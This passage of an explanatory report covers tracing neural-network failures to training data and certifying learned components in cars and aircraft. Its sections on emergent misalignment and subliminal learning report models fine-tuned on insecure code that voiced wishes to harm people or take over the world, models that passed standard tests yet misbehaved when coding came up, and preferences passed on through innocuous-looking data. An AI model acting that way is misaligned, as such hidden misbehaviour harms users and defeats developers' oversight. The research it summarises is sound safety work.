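For that reason, most research on seeds in language models uses fairly small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a public collection of 50 training runs with different starting weights and data orders, covering five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds differ in their next-token predictions. The predictions rapidly became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed that last stage. Predictions were most similar for frequent words and function words such as "the", and least similar for rare words and content words.

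*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that the variation between training runs can't be divided into a part due to the starting weights and a part due to the order of the data. In models with 300 million weights, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone produces nearly all the variation, so the two contributions don't add up to the total. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the pattern agrees with earlier work that the paper cites.

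Fine-tuning is also sensitive to seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on one language test varied across five seeds with a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). No seed did best on every task.

Other results are mostly consistent across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a preliminary stage of training on synthetic data helps models of 3 billion weights, using three seeds. In every broad category of task, the effect went in the same direction for all three. But on a test of grammar, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with a single seed could have concluded that the extra stage helped or that it did harm.

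Average ability is therefore much more stable than behaviour on particular kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same in an older language model, BERT, which they trained five times and then fine-tuned 20 times from each result. On a test of sentence similarity, the models' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The models also associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between those associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, a variation that a developer who checked only the similarity scores would not have noticed.

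### Eighty answers to one question

A trained language model can also give different answers to identical requests. At a temperature of zero, which removes the random choice of words, the answers should be the same.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. The company's engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

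The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,238 and rounds up to 1,240. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference like this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

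A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, and the program divides up its additions differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines found that this is why the order of additions changes, rather than parallel processors finishing at unpredictable moments, as engineers often assume. The same batch always gives the same results, but a user can't control how many other people are using the server, so the answers seem random.

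The engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions for a request. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

This is an ordinary engineering defect. Engineers could have required that an answer not depend on other users' requests, and they could trace a violation to particular routines in hand-written code. The defect can hinder an investigation because replaying a harmful request on a busy server may not reproduce the harmful answer. With the fix, the same request gets the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

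### Influence functions, step by step

To trace a failure to the training data, an engineer could remove one example, retrain the network and see whether the failure disappears. Doing this for every example in a training set of 100,000 photographs would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Researchers have applied them to neural networks since 2017.

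For a training example z and a test case q, the influence score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the list of slopes of the loss on z, one for each weight, and ∇L(q) is the same list for the test case q. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, which is how quickly its slopes change as the weights change. Removing z should increase the loss on q if the score is positive and decrease it if the score is negative.

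A network with a single weight, w, illustrates the calculation. It estimates distance as w times the input. Suppose that 100 training examples all have an input of 2. The label is 10 metres in 99 of them and, by mistake, 20 metres in the other. Training settles on a weight of 5.05, which gives the lowest average squared error. The network later receives an input of 3 and estimates 15.15 metres, but the vehicle is 12 metres away. An investigator wants to know whether the wrong label caused the error.

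1. The slope of the loss on the mislabelled example is 2 × (10.1 − 20) × 2 = −39.6.
2. The curvature is 2 × 2² = 8.
3. Dividing the slope by the curvature, and then by the number of examples, gives −0.0495. This is the estimated change in w if the example had been missing. Retraining without it would in fact lower w by 0.05, to exactly 5.
4. The slope of the loss on the failure is 2 × (15.15 − 12) × 3 = 18.9. Multiplying this by −0.0495 gives an estimated change of −0.94 in the squared error.

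The actual change is −0.92, from 9.92 to 9, so the estimate is good. It attributes little of the error to the wrong label, and without that label the network would still have been 3 metres out.

For a real network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries and is too large to invert directly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways around this, all of which first compress the lists of slopes. The simplest, GradSim, ignores curvature and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the slopes, in separate blocks. K-FAC builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables.

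The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the curvature is positive in every direction, but developers of real networks usually stop earlier. Engineers can add a constant to H to make it usable, though Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that such corrections change what the score measures. The problem is worse for groups of examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains that investigators usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual scores, and reports that standard influence functions are fairly inaccurate when a model has many weights relative to its data.

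### How well the estimates match retraining

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, checked the estimates against actual retraining. They chose 50 passages at random from a small training set of 1,024. With each of 50 random seeds, they trained the language model GPT2-small once on the full set and once without each chosen passage, 2,550 runs in total. For each of 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 removed passages by influence score and by the actual effect of removal. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.36 for an existing method and 0.40 for their own, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

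Influence scores are therefore informative, but they are far too weak to show that a single training example caused a failure. Li and colleagues also made the test easier by averaging both the scores and the effects over 50 seeds to reduce noise, whereas an investigator normally has only the one network that failed.

The scores are more useful for picking out groups of passages. Removing the 128 passages with the highest scores for a given test passage, from a full training set of 232,585, made the retrained model noticeably worse at predicting that test passage. Removing the 128 with the lowest scores made it very slightly better. The experiment used only ten test passages, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other papers in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

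Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring passages include the ones a model learned from. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern from a training set of up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. If only the first model handled the pattern correctly, it must have learned the pattern from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed. The share was as high as 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30 per cent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". A standard text search, which only looks for shared words, found the reflexives every time.

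Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as the capital of France, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both the country and the city. With K-FAC, on a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds mentioned only one. Such sentences may well have contributed, since a model can learn that Paris is a common answer without reading that it is a capital. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. In the removal experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two names, and many that mentioned only one. A retrained model still got about 400 of those facts right, so no small set of sentences was responsible for them.

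These models were small, and nobody has run a comparable test on a large one, because it would require training a large model several times. Li and colleagues calculated scores for a 70-billion-weight model and 3.8 million training examples, which shows that the calculation is now feasible but not that the scores are right. Comparisons with text search don't settle the matter either, because text search beats influence methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

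Li and colleagues give an example of how influence scores can reveal connections that text search can't. In the training data of a 7-billion-weight model, they found a conversation in which a user asks for a hateful monologue set in an imaginary future. The assistant considers the risks, adds a disclaimer and then writes the monologue. This conversation had the highest influence score for many sensitive requests that look nothing like it, including one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. This explanation is a good lead for an investigator, but it isn't yet established because they didn't retrain the model without the conversation.

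### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Sometimes it is clear which dataset caused a failure, but nothing in the dataset resembles the failure. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some, it expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and researchers at OpenAI later linked it to the "toxic persona" feature.

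*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' original misbehaviour rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment's two controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the broad misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The harmful dataset and the educational one both contained insecure code and differed only in the stated reason for it, so an inspector who checked every line of code but not the requests could not have told which dataset was harmful.

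Later work weakens that contrast. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) confirms that the educational models still write insecure code about as often as the others. When the researchers added the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave malicious answers a small fraction of the time. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed the insecure code with harmless training data. The resulting models seemed well behaved in standard tests but misbehaved when an instruction mentioned coding. They misbehaved more often as the share of insecure code rose. A developer could easily test such a model, find nothing wrong and release it.

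Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it by describing an end to the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. A model counted as showing emergent misalignment only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

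GPT-4o showed the effect again. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models with two seeds. Only two models, both very large, showed the effect with both seeds. Three showed it with only one seed, and seven never did. For the three with mixed results, even whether the dataset makes the model misbehave depends on the seed.

The length of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one without significant misbehaviour. In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, that copy had already learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task. They conclude that training for too long causes the effect. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because a non-significant result doesn't prove that a copy is safe, and they chose the stopping points after seeing the results. Still, a company whose model misbehaved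 in this way could reasonably blame the insecure code, the missing explanation for it, the choice of a very large model or the decision to keep training, since changing any one of these might have prevented the failure.

### A preference carried by numbers

The second awkward case for tracing failures to data is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

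1. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

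In one of their experiments, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent before the fine-tuning.

The effect is easier to understand if teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's preference comes from a small change δ to those weights. For any input, the change alters the outputs by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that learns to copy the teacher's outputs by gradient descent moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of that direction with δ is |Jδ|², which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. The argument holds only for small changes, and it fails if the student starts from different weights, because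 the same change to the weights would then have a different effect.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a correction to add to them, giving W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA. B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r (the rank) is their width and α sets the size of the correction. For wolves, the effect was strongest at a rank of 32 and almost vanished at 512. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly. It also depended on context. When they left out the standard opening instruction used in training, the 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9 per cent.

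In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect in much smaller models trained without LoRA, so it can't be purely an artefact of LoRA. They compared each student with control students that had learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model, and varied what teacher and student had in common. The results below are for models with 160 million weights.

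| What teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is much stronger when models share starting weights, as the mathematical argument suggests, but it sometimes occurs when they don't. Between unrelated models it is usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no real transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction.

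The numbers contain a trace of the preference, but a reader would not recognise it. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher produced each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In the 160-million-weight models, these lists still passed on between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect. In a group of larger models, they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more there. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a preference that is similar to the teacher's but not the same.

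An investigator who searched the student's training data for the source of its interest in wolves would find 10,000 lists of numbers. Influence scores might pick out some lists as more important, but a reviewer could not say what was wrong with any of them. The useful evidence is a record of which model wrote the lists, the kind of data lineage Khlaaf wants developers to keep. But that record may not be enough to explain the student's behaviour. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues gave teachers their preference through specially written documents. When they moved the sentences about the animal from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about as biased but passed much less of the preference on to their students. An investigator might therefore also need the teacher's training data, which the company that trained the student may never have seen.

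## Attempts to certify learned components

Engineers who want approval for a learned component cannot show a regulator the usual chain from requirement to code. Since about 2017, carmakers, aviation authorities and universities have tried to work out what to show instead. Most of their proposals combine records of the data and training with test results, but none lets anyone trace a requirement to a particular weight.

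### Questions from the car industry

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes six workshops with Swedish vehicle engineers and a 2017 survey of 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries. The engineers couldn't answer basic questions about ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, such as whether a neural network counted as a single software unit or a larger component, and what complete test coverage would mean for one. Defining verifiable low-level requirements seemed to be one of the greatest difficulties.

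They also asked whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure, since ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for hardware. But a network's mistakes are systematic. Two cars with the same network would misjudge the same van, so a second copy of the network would be no use as a backup.

Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 29 said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate machine-learning features. Only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. One railway tester predicted that traceability would be critical for finding the root causes of failures. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample isn't representative, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. They also reviewed 64 papers and found that none of the proposed solutions dealt with specifying requirements.

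Car standards have since moved away from the hardware analogy. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the conditions. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that this standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, and targets that testers can use to argue that the system meets the criterion. A network that misjudges one van in 10,000 may therefore be acceptable if the rest of the car can cope with that error rate.

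ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of an AI component, including its datasets, and calls for a structured argument that the component is safe enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that needs less agreement than a full international standard.

### The W-shaped process

In aviation, the best-known proposal came from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. In a ten-month project that ended in March 2020, they adapted the V of conventional development to neural networks. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, with some corrections. For the camera network that estimates distances, the adapted V would have the following steps.

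1. Requirements management: engineers use ordinary aviation methods to work out what the whole system needs from the network, such as distances accurate to within a metre.
2. Data management: they collect and label photographs to suit those requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Learning process management: before any training, they decide which architectures to try, how to measure success, how to choose a winner and which computers and software to use.
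4. Model training: they train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and keep the best.
5. Learning process verification: they evaluate that one network on the test set, study how it fails and pass the failures to the safety assessors.
6. Model implementation: they convert the network to run on the vehicle's own computer, perhaps storing each weight with fewer digits.
7. Inference model verification: they check that the converted network is fast enough, fits in memory and is still accurate.
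8. Independent data and learning verification: they check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Requirements verification: they test the finished component against the requirements from the start.

The path forms a W, going down to training, up to evaluation of the trained network, down again to the vehicle's computer and up to the final checks.

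One correction concerns the test set. Cima and colleagues write that the 2020 wording was misleading, because engineers should finish all repeated training and comparison before they use the test set. If a team tests 200 networks, each with a true accuracy of 95 per cent, on the same 1,000 photographs, and the networks' mistakes are independent, the best one will score almost 97 per cent by luck alone. If the team kept that network and reported its score, it would overstate the network's accuracy.

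Three things take the place of low-level requirements in this process. Data requirements specify what the photographs must contain. The operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work, defines where the test results are supposed to hold. Checks on the learning process establish whether the team trained and chose the network as planned.

These give an investigator things to check after the camera network misjudges the white van. If the data requirements included vans at dusk but the training set has none, someone failed to meet a requirement. If the accident happened in fog and the design domain excludes fog, the system should not have operated. The investigator can also run the photograph through the network's original and converted versions. If only the converted version gets it wrong, the fault arose during implementation, and engineers can trace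 it much as they would in ordinary software.

But both versions may be wrong even when the data is complete and the weather is clear. The network has then failed its top-level requirement without breaking any requirement below it. If the top-level requirement allows a certain rate of errors, the network may not have broken that one either.

A weakness of the design domain is that the car has to recognise when it has left that domain. The National Academies point out that a detector for this may itself rely on machine learning, for example to recognise fog, and will then make mistakes too.

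### Aviation rules still in draft

The report includes a disclaimer that the work with Daedalean created no right to approval. EASA built its guidance on the same process. Its *Concept Paper*, now in its second issue, covers two levels of application: AI that assists a person and AI that works in a team with one. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07, with comments due by February 2026. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it.

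The industry's own standard, which will be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025.

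The publication date has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of EUROCAE's web page for the committee gave a target of 31 December 2025. In a presentation that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. Tan (2026) still calls the document a draft in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. A manufacturer seeking approval for a learned component today therefore has no finished counterpart to DO-178C to follow.

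### Building the argument with AMLAS

A manufacturer can still write a safety case without a finished standard. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for writing one for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the argument, in which engineers fill in a claim, its supporting evidence and its assumptions.

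In one of their examples, a car must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. "Identify" has no exact meaning for a network that draws boxes on a picture, so the engineers translate it into specific requirements. One is that each box be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Others require the network to detect people in any pose, with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

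The engineers then write requirements for the data, under four headings.

| Property of the data | Example from AMLAS |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Pictures come from the height of a car's camera, not from the air. |
| Completeness | Pictures cover all times of day, including headlights and street lighting. |
| Accuracy | Labels mark each pedestrian at the point nearest the road. |
| Balance | Records of patients include enough women if doctors will use the model for both sexes. |

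The last example refers to a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, and 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men. The quality of the labels can matter just as much. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal photographs in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

Anyone can check requirements like these without understanding the network. An investigator who finds too few women in the data knows which requirement was broken and who was responsible for meeting it. But showing that the shortage caused a particular wrong diagnosis would require retraining the model on better data, and even then the result might depend on the random seed.

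The translation from "identify pedestrians" to a limit on box sizes is harder to check. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they specify, and they accept that credible requirements for an open environment are very hard to write. Under AMLAS, engineers are expected to justify their translation and have experts review it, but AMLAS doesn't provide a way to calculate whether 10 per cent is the right limit.

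### Where the York trace breaks

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later paper partly by the same people, attempts the whole translation. It starts from a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane and works down to a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side.

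| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception system | Don't misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared error below 0.66 metres |

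Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe the study as the first to show in detail that engineers can specify effective, traceable requirements for such a component. The upper part of the chain of requirements is convincing, but the links to the network are weaker.

The biggest difficulty is converting a failure rate per hour into an accuracy per frame. The study's figures imply a camera that takes 100 frames a second. A network with an accuracy of 0.889 would then get about 11 frames wrong every second, or 40,000 an hour, in a car that is allowed to fail only once in 100 million hours. Both figures can hold only if the errors seldom come in long runs. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the chance of 143 wrong frames in a row would be effectively zero. But if the network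 can't detect one kind of faded marking, it will get every frame of a road with that marking wrong. The researchers recognise this and say that developers must eliminate such failures, because a probability calculation can't account for them.

For cases in between, they assume that errors persist to some extent, which gives a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame and so a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then choose a minimum of 0.889 instead, explaining that they balanced the calculated figure against the car's other safeguards and the results of offline validation, but they give no calculation. The change allows about four times as many errors and makes the requirements inconsistent, because the limits on recall and precision still come from the stricter figure.

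Mean squared error is measured in square metres, so the researchers can't reuse the limit of 0.66 metres unchanged. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception system allows. Even with the right units, a limit on the average wouldn't prevent a few very large errors.

An engineer investigating why a car left its lane could follow the links only as far as an accuracy figure, because Shahbeigi and colleagues leave requirements for the dataset to future work. They also derive their figures for only one set of driving conditions. The written chain is still useful, since a reviewer could not find the jump from 0.973 to 0.889 if the paper did not record both numbers.

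### ACAS Xu and what a proof can establish

The networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, are much easier to check, because engineers already had a complete table of the right advice. The table was more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

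Testers can compare a network with the table at every entry, but an aircraft can be in a situation that falls between entries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore used formal verification in *Reluplex* (2017), which can cover every input in a range. Their method relies on a ReLU neuron having only two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula.

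The small network from the discussion of weights, f(x) = ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x + 1), shows how this works. Suppose f is required never to exceed 4 when x is between 0 and 1. Both neurons are on throughout that range, so f(x) = 3x + 1, which reaches its maximum of 4 at x = 1. This proves that the requirement holds for infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and so, in principle, 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that considers the two modes of a neuron separately only when it has to. They used it to prove, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. The program ran out of time on some other rules. In one case it found an input that made a network break a rule and disagree with the table, and the researchers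 planned to retrain that network.

This is the strongest evidence anyone has produced about a learned component of this kind, and engineers can run the same proof again after retraining. But the rules cover only what the networks advise, not whether the two aircraft miss each other. When the program finds an input for which a network breaks a rule, it doesn't identify a faulty weight, so the remedy was more training. The networks were also prototypes, so the proofs didn't amount to approval for use in flight.

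The method is hard to extend to cameras. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that such methods can handle only a limited number of neurons or changing inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, but a photograph may have millions. Photographs also have no table of right answers and no full specification. Most proofs about image networks are therefore narrower, showing for example that very small changes to one particular picture won't change the network's answer.

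### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. They reasoned that training keeps average errors low by accepting more errors in rare cases, so nobody can guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Formal methods don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

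They still think engineers can specify a learned component in terms of data. In the approach they favour, engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each. To estimate how much data a scenario needs, they train on increasing amounts and plot the results. Suppose the network is wrong 4 per cent of the time with 10,000 pictures and 2 per cent with 40,000, so quadrupling the data halves the error rate. An error rate of 1 per cent would then take 160,000 pictures, which is feasible. One error in a million would take 16 trillion, so the engineers would have to find another safeguard.

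A separate team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. If the two teams' requirements largely agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are right. Testers also have to look for shortcuts. The National Academies mention a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, and suggest changing the backgrounds of test pictures to expose such shortcuts.

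Some assumptions still cannot be checked before the system is in use. For example, a car must be able to detect when an object is unlike anything in its training data, and engineers need examples of such objects to test this. But they will usually want to train the system on those examples too, and then the objects are no longer new to it. Engineers can therefore only guess the error rate on future unfamiliar objects from the ones they have already found.

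The National Academies also want regulators to shift from investigating after accidents to requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it comes into broad use. Whether manufacturers can demonstrate this by testing depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### How much testing is enough

If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, its chance of getting through one hour without a failure is 1 − p. Its chance of getting through an n-hour test is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For engineers to be 95 per cent confident after a failure-free test that the true rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent. Otherwise a system with a failure rate of p could too easily have passed by luck.

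Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the engineers need about 3/p hours without a failure. Tan cites the same rule as an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n successful trials.

For one failure in a billion hours, p is 10⁻⁹ and the test takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years is lower because it is for a billion hours of testing, which gives only about 63 per cent confidence even if there are no failures. York's target for the lane-keeping car allows ten times as many failures, but testing for it would still take 300 million hours, or about 21 billion miles at the speed in the study.

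A single failure during the test raises the total time required to about 4.7/p hours. If the engineers respond by retraining the network, they have a different system and, strictly speaking, have to start the test again.

The rule also assumes that test conditions match those in service. Burton explains that they never quite do, because matching them would require weighting each input by how often it will occur on the road, and nobody knows those frequencies exactly. If the camera network is wrong on 1 per cent of daytime pictures and 20 per cent of dusk pictures, a test set with 5 per cent dusk pictures gives an error rate of just under 2 per cent. In a country where a quarter of driving happens at dusk, the same network would be wrong almost 6 per cent of the time. Burton concludes that black-box testing will typically not be enough, and that engineers also need evidence about how and why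 the model goes wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that for ordinary software, knowledge of the design reduces the amount of testing needed. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this works the same way for neural networks. A network's failures are too easy to find for engineers to hope that it has no serious faults, as they reasonably can with a carefully written program. Measuring how many neurons the tests activate doesn't help much either, because a neuron lacks the clear meaning of a program statement and neuron coverage may have little to do with safety.

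### What driving records can show

Testing is much more practical for cars, because they need only match human drivers, a far lower standard than airliners must meet. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same rule to American roads. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without an incident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

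| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 127 million miles in several American cities by September 2025. The company reported roughly 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The zero-failure rule doesn't apply to injuries because driverless cars do have crashes, so analysts compare the number of crashes with the number expected from human drivers. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes and the driverless cars had four, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

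For injuries, this is strong evidence that the service was safer than human driving. It doesn't settle the question for deaths, because the rule requires more than twice those 127 million miles even if no one dies. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 127 million miles is about 5 million hours of driving, and testing to the aviation standard would take 3 billion hours, about 600 times as many.

The total also combines different versions of the software. If Waymo had released ten versions over that distance, each would have covered about 13 million miles on average, which is enough to reveal a large increase in injuries but far too little to assess the risk of death. A new version is probably similar to the last, so the old miles are still some evidence of its safety, but retraining can change every weight, and nobody can say exactly how much evidence they provide. Freezing the software wouldn't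 be a good solution because, according to the National Academies, a system on open roads has to keep learning about things it hasn't encountered before, such as new kinds of vehicle. Maintaining the system well therefore makes its past record less applicable.

Rare dangers may not appear even in a long driving record. If some combination of events causes a fatal mistake once every 500 million miles on average, there is a 78 per cent chance that it won't happen in 127 million miles. The record also applies only to the roads and weather in which the cars have driven, so a company that expands to a snowy city can't assume its old crash rate will hold there.

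These results also cover an entire service. Waymo's cars combine networks with laser sensors, radar, detailed maps and conventional software, and staff can advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations. A low crash rate may mean that the networks seldom make dangerous mistakes, or that the rest of the system usually catches them. An aircraft maker therefore couldn't use it as evidence that a similar network would be safe with different safeguards.

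Waymo compiles these comparisons itself. The National Academies want a publicly funded, independent body to receive regular reports of crashes and near misses in which a system misread its surroundings, establish their causes, and publish its own analyses. They also want manufacturers to upgrade the systems already in use to remove those causes.

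## Where investigators placed the cause of real failures

Anyone investigating an accident has to decide how far back to trace its cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) defines a contributing factor as something without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have done less harm. Most accidents have several such factors, which can range from a line of code to the way a company is run. Two well-documented failures of engineered systems show how far investigators can trace a failure when people designed every part.

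### Ariane 5

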